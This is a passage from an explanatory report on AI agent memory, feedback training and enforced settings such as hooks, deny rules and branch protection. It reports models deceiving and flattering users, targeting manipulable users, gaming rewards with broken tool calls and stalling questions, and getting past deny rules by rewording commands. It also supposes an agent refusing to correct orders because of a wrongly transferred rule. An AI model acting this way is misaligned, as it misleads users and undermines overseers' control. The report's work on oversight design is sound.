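Another comparison used only follow-up questions on the same subject as the claim. Without any correction, the failure rates were 36.3% for Hermes-Agent and 37.9% for OpenClaw. When the user took the claim back in conversation, the rates fell only to 33.6% and 35.1%. Asking the agent to edit its notes lowered them to 30.3% and 31.6%, which makes sense because in the next session the agent reads the notes and not the conversation. Telling the agent to treat all its notes as unverified worked best, at 27.8% and 29.4%, but this would presumably make it rely less on true notes too, and the researchers did not measure how useful the memory remained.

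After two requests to edit the notes, about three quarters of the saved claims were still there. The agent may have written a correction next to the claim instead of removing it. Users who ask an agent to forget something may want to check the file.

With the strong instruction, Hermes-Agent saved the claim in 14.2% of runs, down from 22.8%. By the arithmetic above, that reduction alone should have lowered the failure rate to only about 33%. The rate fell to 29.3%, so the instruction also helped in some other way, perhaps by making the wording of the notes more cautious or the agent more sceptical.

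Some of the failures counted here are debatable. Half of the claims come from an online advice forum, where the top comment served as the right answer, and others are preferences that a user might reasonably want the agent to remember. The scoring model came within one point of human scorers on 88% of a sample of answers, but one point on a five-point scale can turn a pass into a failure. The differences between conditions are more reliable than the rates.

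### When the facts change

A note can also become harmful even if nobody made a mistake. In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) had a simple program choose a tool for each of 160 tasks. For the first 80 tasks, what it had learned about which tool worked mostly stayed true. Then the right choice reversed without warning for 40 tasks. The table shows the program's average success rate on those 40 tasks over 50 runs.

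| What happens to stored lessons | Success after the reversal |
|---|---|
| New ones are added and old ones stay (append-only) | 21.0% |
| The latest success replaces the old entry | 21.0% |
| There is no memory | 30.9% |
| A failure clears the memory | 79.6% |
| Repeated contradiction removes an entry (TEPA) | 95.0% |

Append-only memory did worse than no memory because the program kept following old entries that said to use a tool that no longer worked. Replacing entries with the latest success did no better, because the program could replace an old entry only after succeeding with another tool, and following the old entry kept it from trying one.

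TEPA, the researchers' own method, files each entry under a key that identifies its subject. It counts the results that support the entry (s) and those that contradict it (f), and estimates how likely the entry is to be still valid:

q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

TEPA removes an entry if it has at least five results and q falls below 0.3. That rule alone would be slow, since an entry with ten successes would need 25 contradictions before it was removed. A second rule therefore uses only recent results, and removes an entry if there are at least three and fewer than 34% were successes. The program still makes a few mistakes before either rule applies, which is why its success rate was 95%. TEPA archives removed entries and can restore one if it becomes true again.

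The researchers also give a condition for when memory is worse than none. Suppose an outdated note comes up in a share x of tasks and the agent follows it in a share y of those. Memory does more harm than good when

x × y > b

where b is the improvement that comes from notes that are still correct. If the outdated note comes up in 60% of tasks and the agent follows it half the time, the other notes have to raise success by more than 30 points to make up for it.

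The reversal test used a program with fixed rules, not a language model, and the program could always tell which entries concerned the same subject. When the researchers mislabelled one key in five, TEPA's success rate fell to 77.7%. In a different test, a language model read a series of plainly stated facts, some of which replaced earlier ones. Simple replacement and TEPA both reached 89.0%, compared with 58.3% for append-only memory. So if the programmer tells the agent that accounts has moved to another system, overwriting the old note should be enough. TEPA's extra mechanisms matter when the agent has to infer the change from failures. TEPA is not a general solution, because on a much longer version of the facts test it answered nothing correctly, while append-only memory reached 35%.

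Outdated statements can mislead a model even when its input also includes the current one. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026), the older model Qwen2.5 answered 19 of 100 questions correctly with no memory, 37 with the full history, and 97 when it received only the relevant statement. The last test used a different prompt, and the researchers used the answers to pick the statement, which no real system could do. A newer model might also do better with the full history.

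### Keeping notes correctable

Several of these mistakes would be easier to avoid if each note recorded where it came from. "The programmer believes that all customers share one time zone; not checked" is one line longer than the bare claim, and gives a later session a reason to check the customer database. For proposals, the most important thing to record is whether the user agreed. When Chen and colleagues gave DeepSeek-Flash a list of the assistant's earlier proposals, it handled 4% of the matched pairs correctly. When the list also showed which proposals the user had accepted, it handled 43% correctly, or 73% with its reasoning mode on. The researchers supplied the acceptance labels themselves, so these figures show how well the model could do with a perfect record.

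Chen and colleagues then built a system that keeps such a record itself. For each arrangement, its ledger lists who proposed it, whether the user accepted it, any limits, and the words that support the entry. Before the agent takes an action with consequences, the model finds the relevant entry, and fixed rules determine whether the agent may go ahead or must ask. The system also checks the original conversation. With LangMem as the memory, the rate at which agents acted without authority fell from 30% to 9% for DeepSeek-Flash and from 44% to 8% for Qwen3.8-Flash.

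Part of this benefit comes from checking before the action, not from the ledger. In a test with another memory system, adding the ledger to the same checks raised the share of pairs that DeepSeek-Flash handled correctly from 27% to 44%. For Qwen3.8-Flash, the share rose from 36% to 41%, which could be chance. The rules also closely match the benchmark's definition of a correct action, so the benefit in ordinary use may be smaller.

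Dating facts helps less if the model still sees the old values. *Ground Truth First* (2026) compared two ways of keeping a fact's history. A model answered 72 of 81 questions correctly with separate dated versions of each fact, which put the replaced values back in front of it, and 79 with the history written into the text. The difference is small, but the better format is also easy to write: "Accounts moved to a new system in June. Before that, it needed old orders unchanged."

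An expiry date suits a note with a known end, such as "no releases until Friday", which the harness could drop on Saturday without consulting the model. For most notes, age is a poor guide to whether they are still true. In the plain-facts test by Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, preferring the most recent memories gave 51.0% correct answers and keeping only a recent window gave 58.0%. Neither beat keeping everything. Other systems rank unused notes lower in searches. Ding and colleagues point out that such a note can still come up under the right query, so lowering its rank does not satisfy someone who has asked for a deletion.

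Review by the user works when the user knows enough to recognize a bad note. The programmer would spot "Skip the slow tests" immediately. Review does little against flattery, because someone who wrongly believes that all customers share a time zone will approve a note that repeats this belief. Offline review of old sessions has the same weakness.

Rollback means returning to the state before a bad note was written. Restoring the note itself can be easy, as in Anthropic's hosted service, which keeps earlier versions. Repairing what the agent did in the meantime is much harder. If the note about time zones dates from March and the programmer finds it in June, three months of delivery dates may be wrong, and the agent may have copied the claim into a summary or a skill. To find all of these errors, the programmer would need a record of which notes the agent relied on for each action.

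Few researchers have worked on this problem. In the survey Bronsdon cites, Ding and colleagues sorted 435 works on long-running agents by the operations they covered, often several per work. They found 269 on retrieving stored information and 200 on writing it, but only 88 on tracing how an agent had used it, 66 on forgetting and 27 on rollback. None of the 435 reported how well a system recovered after its memory was corrupted, or what resources the recovery required.

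The survey is not a complete count, but the researchers searched specifically for work on deletion and rollback, so they are unlikely to have exaggerated the shortage. The 27 also include methods that only restore a stored fact, which is far easier than reversing a payment. But the share of works that deal with forgetting, tracing or rollback rose from 12% in 2023 to 46% in 2026.

For now, the programmer could keep the agent's notes under version control to see when the line about time zones first appeared. To find the tasks that relied on it, they would still have to search old transcripts, if the harness has not yet deleted them.

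## Training the model on its users' feedback

When a company trains its model on users' feedback, what the model learns is stored in its weights and affects everyone who uses that version. Nobody can read the weights to find a bad lesson and delete it, as a programmer can with a bad note. Companies accept this because training can change habits that written guidance often doesn't.

### From preferences to a score

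Suppose the agent in the web shop produces two versions of the midnight repair. Version a changes one line, and version b also rewrites old orders. Most people find it easier to choose between two results than to give each a mark out of ten, so developers often collect comparisons. A second model, the reward model, then learns to give every result a score r that fits the choices people made:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

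The function σ turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If r(a) = 1.2 and r(b) = 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and the predicted chance that someone prefers a to b is 0.69. Equal scores give 0.5. Adding five to both scores would not change the probability, so a score has meaning only relative to other scores.

As with Hedwig's coefficients, an unexpected choice changes the scores more than an expected one. Here the correction is proportional to 0.31 if the person chooses a and 0.69 if they choose b.

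The developer then trains the agent's model by reinforcement learning, which makes actions with a high reward more likely. The model writes several answers to a request, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the weights in favour of the answers that scored above average. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model, because otherwise it may drift towards strange text that happens to score well. With a penalty of strength β, the odds of a against b in a perfectly trained model would be

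new odds = old odds × e^((r(a) − r(b)) / β)

If both versions were equally likely before training, the model would produce version a 69% of the time with β = 1 and 98% of the time with β = 0.2. Training can therefore make the model almost always do what raters only mildly prefer. This is welcome if they prefer one-line repairs, but training can amplify a mild preference for flattery in the same way.

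### Early work on human feedback

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, a method in which a person watches a program act and presses a key to approve or disapprove. The program learns to predict these reactions and picks the action it predicts the person will most approve of. People with no programming knowledge taught it to play passable Tetris within a few games.

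TAMER treats a person's reaction as a judgment of the action alone. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, found that the reaction also depends on how the learner is currently behaving. When people trained a virtual dog, those who had seen it improve praised the same imperfect behaviour more than those who had seen it get worse. Their algorithm, COACH, therefore interprets feedback as a judgment of whether an action was better or worse than the learner's usual behaviour. A person's rating of an earlier version of an agent may be a poor guide for the current one, because the person now expects more.

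Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) made preference training practical for large neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. People compared pairs of video clips a second or two long, and a reward model learned from their choices. About 900 comparisons, less than an hour of human time, were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Companies later used the same approach to train chatbots, with paid raters comparing written answers.

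### Signals from people at work

Paid raters have instructions and time to compare two answers, but a user usually sees only one result and reacts to it while trying to get something done. The developer therefore has to infer a reward from that reaction.

| Signal | What it suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting or rejecting a suggestion | Whether it looked useful | People accept code before they have tested it |
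| A thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Whether the person liked the answer | Few people rate, and an answer can be pleasant and wrong |
| Editing the result | Which parts were wrong | The requirements may have changed |
| The next message | Whether the person was satisfied, and often what to change | A follow-up question may show interest, not dissatisfaction |

Even the simplest feedback signal requires developers to decide which user actions count as acceptance or rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a guide to an open-source training system, describes a modified code editor plugin that reports a suggestion as accepted when the user presses Tab, and as rejected if the user edits something else or does not press Tab within 10 seconds. The plugin therefore reports a rejection when a programmer is still reading a long suggestion after 10 seconds, which trains the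 model not to make that suggestion.

### Cursor's suggestions and its agent

In September 2025, Cursor, which makes a code editor, described training of this kind on a large scale. Its Tab model predicts and suggests the programmer's next edit, and it handles over 400 million requests a day. Too many bad suggestions distract people, so the model also has to learn when to suggest nothing. According to Cursor, GitHub's rival tool had used a separate formula with 11 inputs to hide suggestions that people were unlikely to accept. Cursor instead trained the Tab model itself to avoid making such suggestions.

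Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of being accepted earns an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15, so the model does best by showing only suggestions with a chance above 25%. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and any further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

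The training method needs reactions to the current version of the model, because those to an older version describe choices that the new one might not make. Cursor therefore releases a new version to users, collects their reactions and trains again, in a cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and people accepted them at a 28% higher rate. These figures imply that the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). Programmers benefited mostly from having fewer bad suggestions to ignore. Acceptance rates don't measure whether the accepted code was any better.

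Cursor has since applied the method to Composer, the model behind its coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, published by Cursor in March 2026, describes a cycle of about five hours, so the company can release several versions a day. In a comparison between groups of users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often after the training, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The agent also responded 10.3% faster. These gains are small, but whether an edit stays in the code is a better measure than whether the programmer first accepted it, because the programmer has had time to find mistakes.

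### Learning from the next message

A user who types "you should have checked the file first" is both expressing dissatisfaction and telling the agent what it should have done. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses both kinds of information. A judging model classifies the user's message several times as showing satisfaction (+1), dissatisfaction (−1) or neither (0), and the majority result becomes the reward. If the user also explained what to change, the judging model rewrites the explanation as a short hint.

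The system then puts the hint in the context and has the same model go over its old answer again. For each of the likeliest next words at each point in the answer, it calculates

Δ = log π_θ(word | context with hint) − log π_θ(word | context)

Training makes words with a positive Δ more likely and the others less likely, so the model gradually comes to behave without the hint as it would with it. If the hint doubles a word's probability, Δ is 0.69. If it raises the probability from 1% to 20%, Δ would be 3.0, but the system caps it at 1 because extreme values made training unstable.

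Wang and colleagues tested this with three simulated users, all working on school mathematics. A student wanted homework answers that did not look as if AI had written them, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. None stated these preferences in the opening request. The table shows how many sessions each method needed before the agent's first reply satisfied the user in three consecutive sessions, averaged over the users and five trials. Mem0 and Cognee store memories without changing the model's weights.

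| Method | One model shared by all three users | A separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Reward and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Reward only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Training was faster than keeping notes only when the three users shared one model instead of each having their own, perhaps because the shared model learned from all of them at once. The users' preferences never conflicted, since each user gave the agent a different kind of work. The test would be harder if two colleagues wanted opposite things from the same kind of report.

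The tests of success were also crude. The student's answers had to avoid features such as bold text and numbered lists, and the grading had to be at least 100 tokens long. The teacher's comments had to contain phrases such as "well done!", so a comment that praised a wrong answer would have passed.

### When approval becomes the goal

Training on feedback rewards whatever makes people react well, whether or not it helps them. The programmer in the web shop might give a thumbs-up on Monday when the agent reports that the dates are fixed, then discover on Thursday that it changed the old orders. By then the rating may already have made such reports more likely. A model can learn to send reassuring messages without any intention to deceive, as long as it sometimes produces them and earns a higher reward when it does.

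In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users in four settings, including therapy-like conversations and travel bookings. The models learned to tell users that a booking had succeeded when it had failed, and to encourage harmful habits in users who responded well to it. When only 2% of users could be manipulated in this way, the models learned to recognise them and behaved properly with everyone else.

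This makes the problem hard to find by sampling. Someone who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none from that 2% (0.98⁵⁰). Adding safety training, or having another model filter out bad answers during training, helped in some settings but produced subtler manipulation in others. The researchers created simulated users who rewarded manipulation, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from such people, not how common they are.

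A few months later, a milder version of the problem reached the public. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update on April 28. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

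OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes its explanation that this signal is often useful, since "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong", but that the changes weakened the influence of the primary reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen without any single reward being badly wrong:

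| Answer | Primary score | Rating score | Total, 50% ratings | Total, 60% ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.72 |

The flattering answer earns more reward than the honest one only when user ratings make up more than 57% of the total. Since training can turn a small difference in reward into a large difference in behaviour, a modest change in that share may change the model's personality.

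OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the sycophantic update. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an account in an AI newsletter, reports that offline tests missed the problem and that OpenAI had asked its testers to focus on tone and style without mentioning sycophancy. Some testers felt that the model was slightly "off", but real users liked it in trials, and OpenAI released it. Those trials were a weak safeguard because they measured much the same short-term approval that the training had rewarded. OpenAI concluded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It promised to change its training and system prompts and to give users more ways to test models before release.

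Models can also exploit signals other than ratings. A daily.dev summary of Cursor's post reports that Composer learned to issue broken tool calls, which let it avoid a negative reward, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. Asking questions is sometimes good behaviour in an agent, so a developer who only counted complaints might have mistaken this change for progress.

### A test on unfamiliar puzzles

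Cursor and OpenClaw-RL show that training can teach a model what its users like. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, 2026) tested whether training also makes a model better at new problems, and tested various forms of notes alongside it. The benchmark uses ARC puzzles, in which the solver sees a few examples of one coloured grid turning into another, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. Each of 25 puzzles appears eight times over 200 rounds, with a new grid each time, so the solver can reuse a stored rule but not a stored answer.

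The only feedback the agent gets is whether its answer is right. It loses one point for each wrong answer and each example it requests, and the full budget of 16 for a failure. After the last round, Lenton froze the agent and gave it 100 new grids from familiar puzzles and 100 puzzles it had never seen. An identical agent whose memory Lenton wiped before every puzzle took the same tests for comparison.

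The agent ran on Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion weights. For the weight training, a stronger model, GLM-5.3 Flash, wrote what it would have done in each situation the smaller model had met, and the smaller model learned to imitate those responses. The table shows how much of the budget each method saved compared with the wiped agent.

| What the agent kept | Saved on familiar puzzles | Saved on unseen puzzles |
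|---|---|---|
| Its own notes | −1% | −1% |
| A tested program for each puzzle | 65% | 3% |
| Trained weights, one user | 57% | 29% |
| Trained weights, two users | 55% | 40% |
| Trained weights, four users | 51% | 39% |

Storing a program for each puzzle worked at least as well as training when the same puzzle came up again, but didn't help with new puzzles. Notes written by the stronger model didn't help the smaller model with new puzzles either. When the stronger model kept its own notes, it saved about 8% on new puzzles over repeated runs, so notes can help a little with new puzzles.

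With one user, training raised the share of unseen puzzles solved from 19% to 49%. With two users sharing one learner, Lorica reports a rise from about 18% to 62%. The untrained model solved 31% in a simple loop without the harness but only 18% inside it, so about 13 of the 44 points came from learning to use the harness and brought the model back to what it could already do.

The stronger model had also read a page of advice on how to play, such as when to ask for examples. When Lenton showed this page to the untrained model, it saved 9% of the budget on unseen puzzles, and training with one user saved another 19 percentage points. The page alone therefore provided about a third of the total saving with one user. The rest seems to have come from the model getting better at the puzzles themselves.

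The result is weaker evidence about learning from people than the word "users" suggests, because each user was a separate series of puzzles and the lessons came from a stronger model that wrote out its reasoning. Lenton also tried training on wins and losses alone, which is much closer to a user's thumbs-up, but progress stalled after a few early wins. In the main experiment, four users gave no better result than two, although retraining on all the collected examples raised the four-user saving to 46%.

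### Weights compared with notes

| | Notes | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | A person can read each lesson | A person can only test how the model behaves |
| Reversal | Delete or edit one entry | Restore an earlier version, which also loses everything learned since |
| Privacy between users | Separate files can keep users apart | Users who share a model share what it learned |
| Transfer to new tasks | Little in Continual-ARC | Substantial in Continual-ARC |

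Lenton kept every version of the trained weights, so restoring one is easy, but removing the effect of a single piece of feedback requires retraining. If the programmer's mistaken remark about time zones had entered the training data in March, the company would have to go back to the March version and train again on everything except that remark.

Sharing lessons between users raises a privacy problem for both methods. In Continual-ARC's tests with several users, everyone's lessons go into one store, and Lenton warns that something learned from one user could reach another. The benchmark uses abstract puzzles and doesn't measure such leaks. A company can keep each customer's notes in a separate folder and check what is in it. It could also train a small set of extra weights for each customer, but would then lose the benefit that OpenClaw-RL and Continual-ARC found in learning from several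 users together.

Training also costs much more than writing a file. For one user's 25 puzzles, it took 263 hours of computing on high-end chips, which cost about $1,182, plus $71 for the stronger model's answers. Of the 177 rounds of training, 152 produced no improvement worth keeping. A company that spreads the cost over millions of users can afford this more easily than a web shop.

It is not always desirable for a lesson to transfer to other projects either. A better way of testing date calculations would help in almost any project, so it is a good candidate for training. The rule that old orders must stay unchanged for the accounts department applied to only one shop, and stopped applying there when the department moved to another system. The programmer can put the rule in a note that covers only that project, and delete it when it expires. If the rule became part of a shared model,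 an agent in another shop might refuse to correct an order, and its owner would find no instruction explaining why.

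## How guidance in words differs from fixed software settings

Instructions, notes and training all change how likely an agent is to do something, but only software outside the model can rule an action out. Some requirements, such as "never push directly to the main branch", could be written as an instruction to the agent or enforced by software. Programmers usually share code through Git, a system that records every change. The main branch is the official version of the code, and pushing sends changes from one computer to the shared copy. Suppose changes to the web shop's main branch go live within minutes, so the agent should push its repair to a separate branch, where a colleague can review it first.

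### One requirement in four forms

The programmer can type the requirement as a remark in the conversation. This guarantees only that the words reach the model at its next call. In a case nobody foresaw, the model has to work out what the programmer would want. For example, if the checkout page breaks at midnight and no colleague is awake to review the repair, the agent might wait, ask, or decide that an emergency justifies a direct push. The programmer can change the requirement at any time by typing a new remark. The remark fails if the model doesn't follow it or compaction drops it, and it doesn't carry over to a new session. In auto mode, the model that checks actions also reads the remark, but that model can make mistakes too.

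A line in an instruction file reaches the model in every session because the file is loaded again each time. Claude Code passes the file to the model as a user message, and Anthropic warns that there is "no guarantee of strict compliance", especially with vague or conflicting instructions. If a case arises that the line didn't anticipate, the model interprets the line much as it would a remark. Anyone who can edit the project's files can change the line, and so can the agent. In September, Anthropic used "Never push directly to main" as sample text for an organisation-wide instruction file, but even that file doesn't load if a developer starts a session with instruction files turned off.

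A hook is a program that the harness runs at a fixed point, whatever the model decides. Anthropic gives an example that refuses certain deletion commands, and one for pushes could work the same way:

1. The model proposes the command `git push`.
2. Claude Code runs the hook and gives it the text of the command.
3. The hook recognises a push and looks up which branch it would update.
4. If that branch is main, the hook returns a refusal with a reason, such as "push to a separate branch and request a review".
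5. Claude Code cancels the command and passes the reason to the model.

The third step is the main advantage of a hook. A bare `git push` normally updates whatever branch the agent is on, so you can't tell from the command alone whether that branch is main.

A working hook can block an action even in the mode that skips all approval prompts. According to Anthropic, if the hook's script crashes, Claude Code normally reports an error and lets the action go ahead. A colleague whose laptop lacks a program the script needs might therefore have no protection. The hook's author can reverse this default by setting `onFailure` to `block`. The script follows its code even in cases its author didn't foresee, so it would block the midnight repair and might miss an unusual kind of push. Users can edit or switch off their own hooks, and a project's settings can override theirs, but they can't switch off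 hooks that their organisation has installed.

The fourth form is a permission rule, `Bash(git push *)`, on the list of denied actions. Claude Code compares each shell command with the rule and refuses any that match. The rule matches a push inside a longer command such as `cd shop && git push`, but not `git -C . push`, which does the same thing. Anthropic cautions that such a rule "isn't a security boundary". An agent might get past it without meaning to, by trying another form of the command after a refusal.

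This rule also blocks too much. The programmer wanted the date repair prepared for review, which usually means pushing a separate branch, and the rule blocks that push too. A narrower rule against `git push origin main` would allow it but fail to block a bare `git push` from the main branch.

Users can change their own permission rules during a session. A company can prevent this by deploying managed settings, which users can't override, to every developer's machine. On a machine without managed settings or a company login, an add-on called a mod can approve an action that a deny rule blocks. Managed settings can also fail to reach a session. Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* explains that if a company delivers policies by two routes, Claude Code by default follows the higher-ranked one and mostly ignores the other, without a warning. Sessions in Anthropic's cloud don't read a policy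 file stored on a laptop.

Branch protection is a better place for this requirement than any of the four. This setting, offered by services that host Git projects, makes the server reject direct pushes to main. The server checks which branch would change, so the wording of the command doesn't matter, and the limit can cover people and other agents too. *Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (Srikanth, 2026) lists branch protections, tests and required approvals as providing "hard enforcement" alongside OpenAI's reviewing agent.

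### Where Claude Code and Codex draw the line

According to Anthropic, Claude Code enforces settings whatever the model does, while instruction files shape the model's behaviour but are "not a hard enforcement layer". Anthropic recommends settings for blocking commands or files and for requiring a sandbox, and instruction files for code style, reminders about handling data and general behaviour. Anthropic's sample line about the main branch is therefore not enough for a company that needs a guarantee.

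OpenAI makes much the same distinction for Codex. Its *Customization* describes AGENTS.md as shaping behaviour and advises teams to pair it with programs that check the code automatically. *Managed configuration* describes requirements as limits that users can't override, and managed defaults as only starting values. *Agent approvals & security* says that the computer's operating system enforces the sandbox and that network access is off by default. A push to a remote server needs the network, so it would fail inside the sandbox however the agent worded the command.

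The distinction is less clear elsewhere in OpenAI's documentation. OpenAI's *Codex Manual* recommends putting "constraints and do-not rules" in AGENTS.md, where nothing enforces them. OpenAI's *Hooks* calls a hook that inspects actions "a guardrail rather than a complete enforcement boundary", because Codex can often do the same work through a tool that the hook doesn't cover. Hooks also don't always transfer between products. A Claude Code hook can return "ask" to request a decision from a person, but in May 2026 Codex treated that value as an error and let the action continue.

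A documented setting may also not work as described. Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model*, part of a guide to Codex, warns that in April 2026 the agent could read almost any file on a computer regardless of the configuration. Anyone who depends on a setting should first test whether the agent can get around it.

Recent versions of Claude Code read AGENTS.md if the project has no CLAUDE.md, so one line in that file can now guide both agents. The team still has to set up enforcement separately for each agent.

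### How the two kinds compare

| | Guidance in words | Fixed setting |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability | The same context can lead to different actions | The same input gives the same decision |
| Precision | Conveys the purpose, but leaves unclear cases open | Has an exact meaning, which may not be what the author intended |
| Conflicts | The model may follow either instruction | The software applies a published order |
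| Exceptions | The model can recognise one, or wrongly assume one | Somebody has to write it into the rule |
| Testing | Repeated runs, and a judgment of each | One run per case |
| Version history | Shows the wording but not its effect | Shows what the software would have refused |
| A new model | May follow the same words differently | The rule stays the same, but the agent's commands may change |

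Suppose a company bans all pushes, and one project allows pushes to separate branches. If both rules are text, Claude may follow either. Codex gives priority to the instruction file nearest the folder where the agent is working, because that file comes last in the prompt. However, according to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, Codex stops adding files once they total 32 kilobytes. It adds the most general file first, so the most specific instructions are the first to be left out.

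With settings, the outcome is known in advance. Claude Code applies deny rules first, then rules that require a person's approval, then allow rules, regardless of how specific each rule is. The project therefore could not make an exception to the company's ban. Rules about files are more flexible and can, for example, block every file whose name ends in `.env` except `sample.env`.

Settings are also easier to test than guidance in words. OpenAI's *Rules* describes how a Codex rule can include examples of commands that should and shouldn't match, which Codex checks when it loads the rule. Testing guidance means running the agent and judging its work. For review instructions, Srikanth suggests testing them on a change that breaks the rule, a similar change that is safe, and an unrelated change.

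Teams can keep both written guidance and fixed settings under version control. But to reconstruct what a line of guidance did at an earlier date, they also need to know which model the agent was running on. The effect of a setting can also depend on the version of the harness, because developers sometimes change how rules match.

Replacing the model affects written guidance more directly than settings. Claude Code has a command that looks for instructions written for older models, since these can limit a newer one. A new model can also make a setting less effective. A deny rule covers the form of the command that Claude usually writes, so if a new model usually writes `git -C . push` instead, the rule won't block its pushes, even though nobody has edited the rule.

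### What a compliance rate implies over many tasks

A compliance rate of 70% may sound tolerable for a single task, and it is about what the TellOnce experiment reached with its checks on. If each task complies with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n tasks all comply is pⁿ. For ten tasks at 70%, that is

0.7¹⁰ = 0.028

or about 3%. Higher rates also fall quickly as tasks accumulate:

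| Compliance per task | All of 10 tasks comply | All of 100 tasks comply |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3% | Practically never |
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Independence means that the result of one task doesn't help predict the result of the next, which is rarely true of an agent's work. Suppose the agent complies in 95% of tasks in one project and 45% in another, for an average of 70%. In ten tasks from one of the two projects, chosen at random, the agent complies every time with a probability of about 30%, because nearly all the perfect runs come from the first project. With five tasks from each project, that probability is only 1.4%. Compliance can also improve after a correction, or decline during a long session, as McMillan found.

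If an agent has a 70% chance of complying on each of ten tasks, its chance of complying on all ten could be anything from 0% to 70%, depending on how the outcomes are related. At 99% per task, that chance must be between 90% and 99%, so assuming independence matters much less.

Agents probably follow a rule about pushes to main far more than 70% of the time, because the 70% figure comes from requirements that agents often broke. But a company whose agents complete thousands of tasks would expect some violations even at 99.9% compliance.

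The failures of a fixed rule are even less independent. A deny rule that misses `git -C . push` will miss it every time. That is dangerous if nobody has noticed, but a team that finds the gap can close it with one edit. Rewording an instruction, by contrast, might only raise compliance from 70% to 80%.

### What a fixed rule cannot express

A fixed rule covers only what its author could specify in advance. Suppose the programmer wants the agent to explain the important trade-offs of each change. A program can check that the closing message has a heading called "Trade-offs" with at least 50 words under it, but an agent could pass that check with trivial remarks. For the midnight repair, the important point might be that new reports will no longer match the ones the accounts department has already filed. Only a reader who understands the change can tell whether the message covers that.

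A fixed rule can also block work that everybody would approve. With the deny rule in place, the programmer can't authorise an emergency push by telling the agent to go ahead. They have to edit the settings or make the push themselves. The delay can usefully make someone reconsider, but it will cost the shop money if it is losing orders.

Written guidance can work well where a task calls for judgment. Srikanth describes a test of Codex as a code reviewer, on changes that included known violations of a project's written rules. Codex reported 98% of these violations when it had the rules, compared with 58.3% when it didn't. One of OpenAI's rules protects the name of an internal notification. Renaming it would look like routine tidying and the code would still compile, but another OpenAI service depends on the old name.

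OpenAI ran this test on its own product, and Srikanth doesn't give the number of cases. Finding a violation in a finished change may also be easier than avoiding one during a long task. Broad instructions tended to produce needless comments, so Srikanth advises keeping mechanical checks such as formatting in ordinary software.

### Fixed rules that leave the judgment to someone else

Some controls have a fixed trigger but leave the decision to a person. For example, an ask rule makes Claude Code stop at every matching push and get a person's decision, even in auto mode. This suits a requirement with occasional exceptions. People are also more likely to read a prompt carefully when it appears once per task than when it appears 200 times a day.

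The judge can also be a model. A Claude Code hook can have a model check whether the agent's answer explains the trade-offs and, if it doesn't, send the agent back to work with the reason. The harness guarantees that the check runs, but not that the model judges correctly or that the final answer is good. By default, Claude Code lets the agent stop after the hook has blocked it from stopping eight times in a row with no tool call in between. An experimental version of the hook lets the judging model read files and run commands before it decides.

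Even an imperfect judge can help a great deal. If an agent complies in 70% of tasks, and the judge catches 90% of the lapses and gets them fixed, compliance rises to 97%. Assuming tasks are independent, the chance of compliance in all of ten tasks rises from 3% to 74%.

Some of the checks that TellOnce writes from corrections run as ordinary code, which gives the same answer every time. If the model misunderstood a correction, the code will consistently enforce that misunderstanding.

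### Choosing between them

The choice depends on how harmful one violation is, whether a program can recognise it, and how often legitimate exceptions arise. A fixed rule is worth adding to written guidance if

v × c × H > b × L

Here v is the share of tasks in which the agent would break the requirement despite the guidance, c is the share of those violations that the rule would stop, and H is the harm from one violation. b is the share of tasks in which the rule would block legitimate work, and L is the loss from each such block.

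Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agent would push to main in one task out of 500, that a rule would stop 90% of those pushes, and that each push would take eight hours to repair. The rule then saves an average of 0.002 × 0.9 × 480 = 0.86 minutes per task. A ban on all pushes would take more time than it saves if the programmer had to spend two minutes on every task pushing the separate branch by hand. If a hook that checks the branch wrongly blocked one task in 100, and each block took five minutes to sort out, it would still save time overall, because the wrong blocks would add only 0.05 minutes per task.

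The averages are less useful when a single violation could ruin the business. In that case, it is safer to remove the agent's access altogether. For the web shop, the test might give these answers:

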